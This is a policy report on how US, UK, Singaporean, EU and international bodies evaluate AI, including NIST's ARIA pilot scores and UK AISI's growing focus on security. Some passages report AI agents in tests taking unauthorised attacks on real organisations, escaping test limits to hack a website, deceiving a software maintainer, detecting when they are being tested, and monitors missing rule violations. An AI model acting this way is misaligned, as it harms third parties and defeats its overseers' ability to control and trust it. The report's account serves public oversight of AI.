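AISI keeps its societal researchers in the same institute as its hacking and biology testers, but the US government separated the two kinds of work. The US AI Safety Institute, housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested frontier models. A different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, ran a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which studied what happens when people use AI.

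NIST announced ARIA in June 2024, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*. ARIA tests applications, such as a travel planner built on a language model, instead of the model alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute was urging AISI to do something similar at the time. Rumman Chowdhury, whose work with AISI had ended by February 2024, helped write the plan for ARIA's pilot.

### Three ways to test an application

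NIST ran the pilot in two phases, in October and December 2024. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application handled at least one of three everyday tasks, which stood in for more serious risks.

| Scenario | What users want | What an attacker tries to get | Risk it stands for |
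|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without its plot twists | The ending, or a refusal to share harmless facts | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Recipes that suit their diet | A recipe with a prohibited ingredient | Failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Help with planning a trip | A made-up landmark or an impossible route | False information stated with confidence |

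NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer typically asked the application a fixed list of questions. The Meal Planner list had eight questions about a Fourth of July meal of hamburgers and hot dogs, including requests to adapt it for a vegetarian, a $50 budget, a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease.

In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. For example, NIST's instructions suggested trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

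In field testing, people used the application as they might at home. They chose their own series, meal or trip, chatted for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

An application can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a meal planner correctly leaves out nuts when the scripted question mentions a nut allergy. A red teamer might still get it to suggest almonds by claiming they aren't nuts. A field tester might mention the allergy once, ask for ten more recipes, and find cashews in the ninth.

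The trivial scenarios let researchers test applications without endangering anyone, for example by asking volunteers to extract the ending of a television series. But these scenarios are useful only if applications that fail on them also tend to fail on the real risks, and the pilot provided no evidence of that. The connection between recipes and bias seems particularly weak, since a meal planner could respect every allergy and still suggest cheaper food to people with foreign names.

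### How ARIA calculates a score

NIST combined the results into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which measures how well an application keeps working across different real-world situations and user expectations. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

The index is structured as a measurement tree, a term used in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Individual answers are at the bottom and each level summarises the one below, so a reader can trace the overall score back to the answers that produced it. The answers came from expert annotators, who read and judged the conversations, and from red teamers and field testers, who gave their own impressions. Unlike AISI in its study of fraud, NIST did not use an AI grader for these scores.

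The travel planner's red-teaming score shows how the calculation works. The annotators' answers to eight questions averaged 3.52. The red teamers' own answers averaged 2.24, based on how many of their attacks had succeeded and how relevant the application's replies were. The mean of 3.52 and 2.24 is 2.88. NIST calculated scores for model testing and field testing in a similar way, though it used the median for field testers' answers. The overall score is the highest of the three:

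overall score = max(model testing, red-teaming, field testing) = max(0.72, 2.88, 2.36) = 2.88

NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the seven applications.

| Measure | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing, annotators only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
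| Field testing, users only | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score means that good results on some tests can't offset a bad result on another. But the overall score may then depend on the least reliable test. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, where the samples were small. Without that test, its overall score would be 3.39, lower than the TV guide's. NIST warns against comparing the three applications, partly because they did different tasks and partly because the index doesn't yet include a measure of its uncertainty.

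The averages lower in the tree cause a different problem because they count superfluous information as much as whether an application broke its rules. A rambling answer could therefore raise the score as much as a dangerous recipe. In field testing, annotators gave all three applications about 7.4 for superfluous information, by far their worst marks at that level. Without that question, the annotators' field score for the meal planner would fall from 3.56 to about 2.92. NIST says it will explore giving some questions more weight than others.

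### What the pilot found

The most interesting result is that field testers saw less risk in the travel and meal planners than the expert annotators did. Users may have cared less about small flaws, or they may not have noticed mistakes. Someone who doesn't know that soy sauce usually contains wheat won't notice when a recipe for a person with coeliac disease includes it, and may rate the recipe as helpful. If such mistakes are common, user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people are relying on an application too much.

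For the TV guide, the gap was reversed, with field testers giving it 5.00, the middle of the scale, and annotators giving it 3.58. Users found it incomplete and not very helpful, but their score for revealed spoilers was 0. The annotators did find violations of its rules, which also prohibited withholding information that users were allowed to have. One plausible explanation is that the application avoided spoilers by saying too little.

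Greenberg and colleagues say that users and annotators were generally more favourable than unfavourable. The recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, unnecessary content and broken rules.

It is hard to say how often the applications broke their rules. Seven annotators worked on 508 conversations across the pilot. Their definite answers on whether an application had broken a rule were 185 yes and 445 no, a violation rate of 29%. A second set of judgements, which NIST calls "calibrated", had 49 violations and 218 non-violations, a rate of 18%. Either figure would overstate the rate in ordinary use, because some of the conversations came from red teamers who were trying to cause violations.

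The example scores drew on 51 red teamers but only 19 ordinary users, the field testers. That was enough to try out the method, but not to find out whether an application works less well for older people or people who speak English as a second language.

In its overview of ARIA, NIST also listed fairness and the management of harmful bias among the qualities the program could assess. The published example scores cover only validity and reliability, meaning whether the application does its intended job and does so consistently. In the questionnaire, field testers reported whether they trusted the application and whether they were likely to prepare the meal or take the trip it recommended. Those answers would have been the most relevant to societal impact, but NIST did not include them in the example scores.

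ARIA also can't show whether people would be better off without the application, because it has no comparison group that plans a meal with a cookbook or a search engine. AISI's experiments on persuasion and advice usually compare people assigned to different conditions, which makes them better than ARIA at measuring how AI affects its users, though worse at finding specific faults in a product.

### An unpublished red-teaming event

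Humane Intelligence, Chowdhury's non-profit, held another red-teaming exercise in October 2024, at a cybersecurity conference in Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how the organisers chose participants from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. Two teams attacked office software from four owners of AI models. They also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful for planning such attacks.

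The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 participants found 139 new ways to break the systems. Nobody had published the results of the exercise when the article appeared in 2025. The article describes the exercise as part of ARIA, whereas *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* mentions only an undisclosed government partner.

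The evidence of political pressure is second-hand, and agencies can have other reasons to withhold a list of working attacks. But NIST could have published what participants thought of the risk list without revealing any attack, and companies that use the list would have benefited.

### Whether ARIA continues

NIST planned the first full evaluation in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI program for spring 2025, with many more testers than in the pilot. There is no sign that it took place. The program's online library contains only material from the pilot, and NIST did not publish the pilot report until November 2025.

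ARIA has continued in a different form. In March 2026, NIST told its advisory committee that the programme was "providing resources for organizations to evaluate their systems" (NIST, 2026). On 18 September, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the parts of an ARIA-style test. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads the division that runs ARIA, had already said that agencies and industries could adapt the scores to the risks they were willing to accept.

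A related project requires less of NIST itself. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of a system's effects. The organisation puts the system through different tests, like the events in an athletics competition, and compares the results with its own goals.

This approach could reach far more products than NIST could test itself. A hospital could run an ARIA-style test on its own patients' questions, with nurses as testers. But a company that tests its own product can keep the result secret, and two companies that choose different questions will get scores that can't be compared. NIST always said that ARIA was not for oversight or certification, so even a full evaluation would not have kept a bad product off the market, but it would have given the public results from an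 independent tester.

### Fairness leaves the partner agreements

The US AI Safety Institute worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. In early March 2025, NIST sent these partners a new version of their research agreement. Biometric Update reported that NIST had told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

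According to B&T's summary of a Wired report, the earlier agreement encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. The new one replaced this with a request to reduce "ideological biases" and dropped a reference to developing tools that identify misinformation.

The change came less than a month after AISI dropped bias from its remit, but the American agreement kept the subject and changed which biases mattered. Researchers can test for political bias much as AISI tested for class bias, for example by giving a model the same speech twice and changing only the speaker's party. The limits of the science therefore did not force NIST's choice of priorities.

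Under the new wording, a university could still study fairness with its own money, and NIST kept the subject in some of its publications. For example, the red-teaming instructions in its November 2025 report on ARIA still describe the Meal Planner as a stand-in for "harmful bias".

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework among its future work. The removal may eventually matter more than the partner agreement, because ARIA and the TEVV-Athlon both build on the framework. A company that follows a guide with no mention of misinformation is less likely to test for it.

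### From US AISI to US CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). MeriTalk quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for too long. He said the centre would evaluate fast-developing commercial systems and make sure they remained secure.

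When Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, it kept the societal teams but renamed them. The American institute, which replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation", had no published programme of societal research before the change. The joint tests of Claude and o1 in 2024 showed that US AISI had already concentrated on biology, hacking and software development under Biden.

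The word "safety" was removed from the partner consortium's name in May 2026. The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop noted that it was unclear what it had been doing. The National (2026) reported that it now has six task groups and will focus on AI innovation and adoption.

President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA officials hurrying to carry out the order. By October 2026, US CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

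### What US CAISI tests now

The centre's mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. In March 2026, NIST divided its testing into four kinds:

- general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics
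- dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology
- new models from China
- the resistance of AI agents to attacks that trick them into working for somebody else

Neither these projects nor the centre's newer ones are about how AI affects its users. In May 2026 the centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of risks from models' knowledge of chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the centre.

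US CAISI's tests of Chinese models come closest to societal research. Besides measuring the models' capabilities, the centre has checked whether DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. A model that gives millions of people a slanted account of history could plausibly affect their beliefs, but the centre tests only what the models write, not how it affects readers. Its remit on influence is also limited to adversaries' systems, so it would not cover an American chatbot that misinforms American voters.

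US CAISI is also interested in how people use AI at work, mainly because it wants more people to use it. Under the Action Plan, NIST is to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. The centre has held virtual discussions on what prevents hospitals, schools and financial firms from adopting AI, to plan tests that would lower those barriers. This research overlaps with AISI's pilot study of work. Research on adoption could lead to a safer system if doctors are avoiding the current one because it makes mistakes, but research designed to increase adoption could easily miss the problem of doctors trusting a system too much, because their use of it would look like success.

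A NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems, which NIST lists among US CAISI's work, uses workshops and a review of existing research to identify current practices and difficulties. It covers how organisations could do this monitoring, so it does not provide data on harm to users.

### A small centre under closer control

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. On that budget, it would struggle to pay for experiments on the scale of AISI's persuasion studies even if its remit allowed them. It has also lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

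By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a story from The Information in which a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three senior staff.

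Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but independence is especially valuable for societal research because its results often concern popular American products rather than foreign rivals or criminals.

The centre still publishes some work. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using AI, which AISI's cyber researchers planned to measure in their experiments with novices. Similar experiments could show whether a chatbot helps people fill in a benefits claim correctly, so good guidance could also be useful to societal researchers.

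### Cultural bias in Asian languages

Singapore's government took up research on AI bias just as Britain and the United States were moving away from it. In late 2024 its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get four language models to produce culturally biased answers, in English and in their own languages. The regulator published the results in February 2025.

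Local participants matter because stereotypes differ from place to place. A test written in the United States might check how a model describes black and white Americans. Translating it into Indonesian or Tamil would not add questions about the ethnic groups, religions or regions that speakers of those languages stereotype. People who live with those prejudices know what to ask and can recognise subtle insults that a translator would miss.

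A red-teaming exercise can show that such biases exist, but not how often ordinary users encounter them, because participants are looking for failures. If participants find twice as many biased answers in Thai as in Vietnamese, the model may be more biased in Thai, or the Thai team may have been more skilled or had more time. Researchers could turn the successful prompts into a fixed test and run it on every new model.

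### Manipulation in the European code

The European Union relies more on rules than on government experiments. Its AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code gives harmful manipulation, a societal subject, the same formal status as weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, which dominate testing in Britain and the United States. Developers of the most advanced models must assess all four as systemic risks.

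The code's concept of manipulation is fairly narrow, covering mainly AI that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. A chatbot that deceives millions of voters would clearly qualify, but one that makes a lonely user more dependent on it probably would not, unless the effect was widespread. However, the code also asks developers to look for further systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health and to non-discrimination.

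AISI has run large experiments on persuasion but can't make a company act on the results. The EU's AI Office can require companies to assess manipulation, but the companies themselves do much of the research. If the AI Office received only a fairly small study, such as Google DeepMind's experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, it would have reason to ask for a larger one. AISI's published methods could help it judge what size is adequate.

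The code requires companies to study manipulation but contains no findings about it. Its effect will depend on whether companies assess the risk well and whether the AI Office challenges those that don't.

### What ten governments have tested together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. AISI lists three joint tests, the first in November 2024.

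The second, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia contributed researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

This is a question of fairness, although the Network describes it as one of safety. If a model refused 95 of 100 requests for help with self-harm in English but only 80 of 100 in Kiswahili, it would give Kiswahili speakers a dangerous answer four times as often. A developer that tested only in English would not know. The same exercise could help security testers, because a criminal can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards.

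The third test, in July 2025, was about AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*). Societal impact research also studies privacy and fraud, but the purpose of this test was to improve ways of testing agents. Testing whether an agent leaks a customer's address can't show how often such leaks harm customers.

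The Australian accounts of the second and third tests do not list the United States as a participant. The United States remains a member of the Network, and US CAISI hosted a Network meeting on automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025. In February, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would continue to use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported that the Network took its present name that December, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the Network would help its partners find "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The new name avoids the word "safety", which had become awkward in Washington. It also describes the members' earlier work, since all three joint tests were partly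 about how to test.

Societal impact is not a separate subject on the Network's 2026 agenda. In February the Network published AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which followed from the San Diego meeting. NAAIMES's guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), appeared in July. Both cover how to evaluate AI, not which harms to look for.

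Shared methods could still improve societal research. If Japan and France test a model for biased advice with the same number of questions and the same scoring method, they can tell whether it is more biased in one language than in the other. Automated tests capture emotional dependence and manipulation less well, so a guide to participant studies would help more there, particularly for smaller institutes that have never run one.

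The joint tests also give countries with small institutes a practical way to contribute. Building a full programme of its own would be expensive for Kenya, but it can supply speakers who recognise when a model's answer in Kiswahili is wrong or offensive. Australia's published contribution is of this kind.

| Country or group | Body | Societal remit | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | How AI applications perform when people use them | ARIA pilot report (2025), ARIA planning manual and draft TEVV-Athlon framework (2026) |
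| United States | US CAISI, now called CAISSI | No general remit; foreign influence through AI, and barriers to adoption | Tests of narratives in Chinese models; a report on monitoring after release |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Cultural bias in Asian languages | Results of a red-teaming exercise in nine countries (2025) |
| European Union | AI Office | Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with mental health and discrimination among other possible risks | Code of practice, which sets rules for companies' own research |
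| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Contributes to the Network's tests | Accounts of joint tests on languages and AI agents (2025) |
| Nine countries and the EU | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No separate societal programme | Three joint tests, including work on languages, data leaks and fraud; guide to automated evaluation (2026) |

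## 2026: societal research as cyber and loss-of-control risks rise

AISI kept both its societal teams in 2026, while the American centre had none. But ministers, Parliament and AISI's own directors focused increasingly on hacking and uncontrolled AI agents.

In one set of AISI's hacking tests, the length of the tasks that the best models could finish alone was doubling every few months, and AISI found that the doubling had sped up. If the best models can finish tasks that take a specialist one hour, and that limit doubles every four months, the best models a year later can finish eight-hour tasks. Test results from the start of a year are therefore a poor guide to what models can do by the end of it.

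In April, Claude Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations. By July, the latest models that anyone can download performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and warned that new models could now do some of this expert work. According to Reuters, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said later that month that many countries wanted to learn from AISI. The hacking tests were therefore useful to British diplomacy as well as to cyber defence.

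### The July incident

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine hacking test. The testers had given AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see the most the models could do. They ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

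AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and their behaviour was "novel and potentially deceptive", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).

The incident created months of work for AISI, which tightened the security of its tests and investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted an attack nobody had asked for. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

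Parliament was asking about a similar incident, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. None of her questions about AI safety concerned the effects of ordinary use.

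### Seventeen days without early access

Two months after the incident, a White House request interrupted AISI's early access to American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri base this account on a Politico report of 24 September and a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House had reversed its position.

The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security".

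The dispute threatened AISI's best-known service, testing models before their release. If AISI gets a dangerous model only after release, criminals may already be using it, so protecting early access became urgent for AISI and ministers.

### The letter about AI that builds AI

Shortly before Burnham took office, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. But within months, on 20 July, Burnham appointed the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. Four days later he chose Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, to chair an AI Taskforce that would report directly to Burnham and take responsibility for AISI, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

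AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he asked AISI to publish the letter the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) described how companies use their current models to develop the next ones. If AI systems could eventually do all of this work without people, this would be recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs a better one.

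A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), summarises the evidence in the letter. Anthropic reported that AI was leading 26% of its research and development, with people only supervising, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on the company's internal platform. An automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people had read about 50.

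GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, identified 85% of AISI's runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them. When AISI used it to monitor another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. The reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable.

The summary doesn't mention bias, emotional dependence, persuasion of the public or job losses, though a summary can leave things out. AISI's *Technical primer*, a background paper published on the same day, has a similar emphasis, warning that automated research could lead sooner to models capable of hacking or biological misuse, and that progress could outpace efforts to measure the risks.

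Some of the letter's evidence nevertheless concerns societal subjects. If people read only 1 in 2,000 of the records a monitor flags, they are relying heavily on AI in a critical decision. AISI's Societal Resilience team had put overreliance first among its priorities, and its researchers could study how staff choose the 50 records, how often they disagree with the monitor, and whether they check less carefully after months without finding a problem. The answers would matter for control of AI as well as for societal research.

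### Burnham's four principles

Burnham responded on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four "guardrails" that he wanted other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
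- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors".

None of the four mentions a specific societal impact. The last comes closest because it is about public confidence and harm, but its examples are scientific benefits and malicious users. In the same announcement, Burnham mentioned jobs only as something AI could create.

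The principles are broad enough to include societal harms if governments choose to read them that way. A rule on reporting incidents could cover chatbots that encourage suicidal users as well as agents that escape from a test, and independent experts could check for manipulation as well as weapons knowledge. How broadly governments read the principles will depend largely on the international standards that AISI is to publish before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

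### Counting AISI's posts

The table counts the posts on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 and adds four later ones: a Red Team post of 23 November, the letter to Burnham and its background paper, and the Human Influence team's review of 7 December. The last row may omit a few other posts published after 26 October. If AISI doesn't label a post by team, the post's title determines its column.

"Other societal posts" covers grants, partnerships, crime and work. The Red Team and Control teams look for weak safeguards and misbehaving models, and for ways to control such models. The remaining posts, on subjects such as biology, software tools and AISI itself, count only towards the total.

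| Half-year | All posts | Human Influence | Societal Resilience | Other societal posts | Societal share | Hacking and autonomy | Red Team and Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| January–June 2025 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11% | 1 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 21% | 0 | 8 |
| January–June 2026 | 25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 28% | 6 | 3 |
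| July–7 December 2026 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 3 | 4 |

In the first half of 2026, posts on hacking and autonomy rose from none to six, and societal posts also rose, from five to seven. Societal posts fell in the second half of the year, after the July incident. Neither societal team published a post from 8 June until the December review, and Societal Resilience's last post was in March.

The numbers are small, so the fall could be partly due to chance. Before July 2026, 15 of 81 posts were societal, or about 19%. If AISI chose subjects at random at that rate, a set of 20 posts would include no more than one societal post about 9% of the time. AISI doesn't choose subjects at random, but the calculation shows that one half-year with few societal posts is only weak evidence of a change.

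The Human Influence team had also gone longer without a blog post before. It published nothing on the blog between September 2024 and the end of September 2025, yet its large persuasion study appeared in *Science* about nine weeks later.

### What the posts leave out

The team kept working during the 2026 gap. Its study of models' preferences came out in August, and in September its researchers recontacted the participants in their experiments against expert persuaders. Those experiments were the team's largest published study of the year, but by late October AISI's list had no separate post about them.

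The two societal teams are slightly better represented in AISI's research publications than in its blog posts. AISI's research page lists publications on 14 dates between 17 February and 8 June 2026, and on at least three of those dates the work came from one of these teams. The two teams wrote 3 of the 25 blog posts in that half-year.

A post about hacking may also represent far less work than a post about persuasion. AISI has to repeat its hacking tests when an important new model appears, and three of its nine posts on hacking and autonomy in 2026 each covered a single model. The Human Influence team had only three posts in December 2025, when Gausen presented its findings from nearly 100,000 participants.

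The labels are unreliable too. AISI filed its July 2025 article on AI-enabled crime under Societal Resilience, but put a later article on AI-generated child abuse images under its general "Organisation" label. Counting both as security work would reduce the number of societal posts in 2025, and therefore the size of the fall in 2026.

Unpublished advice is probably the largest omission from this count. The public knows what AISI told Burnham about AI research because he asked for the letter to be published. AISI may have sent ministers similar unpublished advice about jobs or companion chatbots. The government's AI and Future of Work Unit has a research arm at AISI, so some private advice on employment seems likely. But AISI also advises privately on hacking and weapons, so there is no way to tell which subjects would make up a larger share of a full count.

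### Money and staff

AISI's grants favour technical research on alignment. The alignment programme has £27 million, almost seven times the £4 million maximum for the 20 systemic safety projects.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in AISI's own spending, because the £27 million includes money from partners. But some of the 20 systemic projects were not about societal impacts, so less than £4 million went to that work. The comparison leaves out the Challenge Fund because AISI has not announced how the fund is divided between subjects.

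The Budget provided another £500 million for security, including testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The announcement gives no breakdown and doesn't mention research on AI's effects on users. If AISI received 1% of the money for that research, the £5 million would exceed the entire systemic grants round.

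AISI doesn't publish staff numbers by team. It had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 and has over 100 now, so the number working on societal impacts could have risen even if their share of staff fell. For example, going from 6 of 30 researchers to 12 of 100 would double the number but reduce the share from 20% to 12%. Job advertisements could show which teams are growing, but there is no public count of vacancies by team.

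AISI still highlights societal research when presenting itself to the public. In October 2026, its homepage featured three pieces of work: a comparison of models' hacking abilities, a partnership with Google DeepMind, and the *Science* study of persuasion.

### The case for putting urgent dangers first

Since AISI was renamed in February 2025, ministers have argued that it should concentrate on the most serious risks. Burnham makes this argument more urgently because he believes the world is nearing a "dangerous tipping point" beyond which people might be unable to control AI.

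The argument depends partly on whether a harm can be reversed. If a chatbot makes people lonelier, its developer can redesign it and many users may recover. If an AI system escapes control, or helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, no later study can undo the damage. An unlikely but irreversible harm can therefore deserve more attention than a common but moderate one.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expressed similar urgency in November, writing that frontier AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks. It cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, as saying that rogue actors were interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. Most of the ten gaps it found in Britain's framework concern power over models and developers, such as access before release and the ability to stop a deployment. None of the ten is a lack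 of research on how AI affects users.

However, the first gap the committee identifies is that Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and hacking tests alone can't fill that gap. To decide how much emotional dependence or bad advice to accept, Parliament would need to know how common they are and how badly they affect people. The committee also wants digital rights and better ways for people to get redress, and both would require evidence of harm to individuals.

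AISI's output in early 2026 suggests that it could respond to a rapid rise in AI models' hacking ability without cutting its societal research. It is less clear whether the institute could also handle a serious incident, an access dispute and a warning to the prime minister.

Delaying societal research can also leave permanent gaps in the data. AISI can run a new hacking test on an old model if the developer keeps a copy. But if it doesn't repeat its survey of emotional use in 2026, researchers won't be able to reconstruct reliably from people's memories how often they confided in a chatbot that year.

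### Whether societal work is being crowded out

In February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the clearest case that security was displacing other subjects, but the debate in 2026 has been more about AISI's powers. For example, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

The near-absence of societal posts since June is consistent with Birtwistle's concern, as is a dispute over a Commons committee's inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. The committee complained in a September letter on the UK Parliament website that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The committee had told AISI that the institute's evidence was central to the inquiry.

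Neither fact shows that AISI moved people or money away from societal research. The July incident would have occupied the managers who arrange meetings with Parliament, and the summer holidays would have slowed any reply. If AISI had moved researchers to other work, the effect on publications might not appear until 2027, because studies with volunteers take a long time. The posts from the second half of 2026 mainly reflect earlier decisions and what the communications staff had time to publish.

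A focus on security could also displace some societal subjects even if the number of societal researchers doesn't fall. The Human Influence team's December review opens with real-world examples of AI influencing people: false identities that help state-linked workers get jobs, recruitment by extremists, and influence operations in many languages. It then adds the July incident, in which a model tried to trick a software maintainer. All four involve an attempt to deceive or recruit someone. The team has also studied companionship and everyday advice, but the review doesn't open with either.

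This choice may just be a good way to explain the research to a security institute. It would matter more if the team stopped studying people who are harmed without an attacker. The April paper on flattery suggests the team had not stopped by then, because a user who asks for advice and receives praise is not under attack.

### Work that needs no early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew a different lesson from the access dispute, arguing in November that AISI could no longer take early access for granted and should develop work that would be valuable without it. Luke Cavanaugh also writes about Britain's position between larger powers. In July, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argued that Burnham would have to balance his domestic priorities against a more difficult international situation.

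Their premise supports societal research well, since AISI's fraud study and its count of agent tools used models or records that were already available. If Washington stopped all early access, researchers could still test how products already on sale affect British users. The partnership with ElevenLabs is an exception because it gives the government access to the company's most advanced voice models.

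But Cavanaugh and Camilleri mainly recommend work other than societal research. They first propose that AISI support Britain's AI assurance industry by maintaining shared testing software and helping set requirements for the firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. They also propose research on international problems, such as how countries could verify that others are keeping an agreement about AI, and how to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

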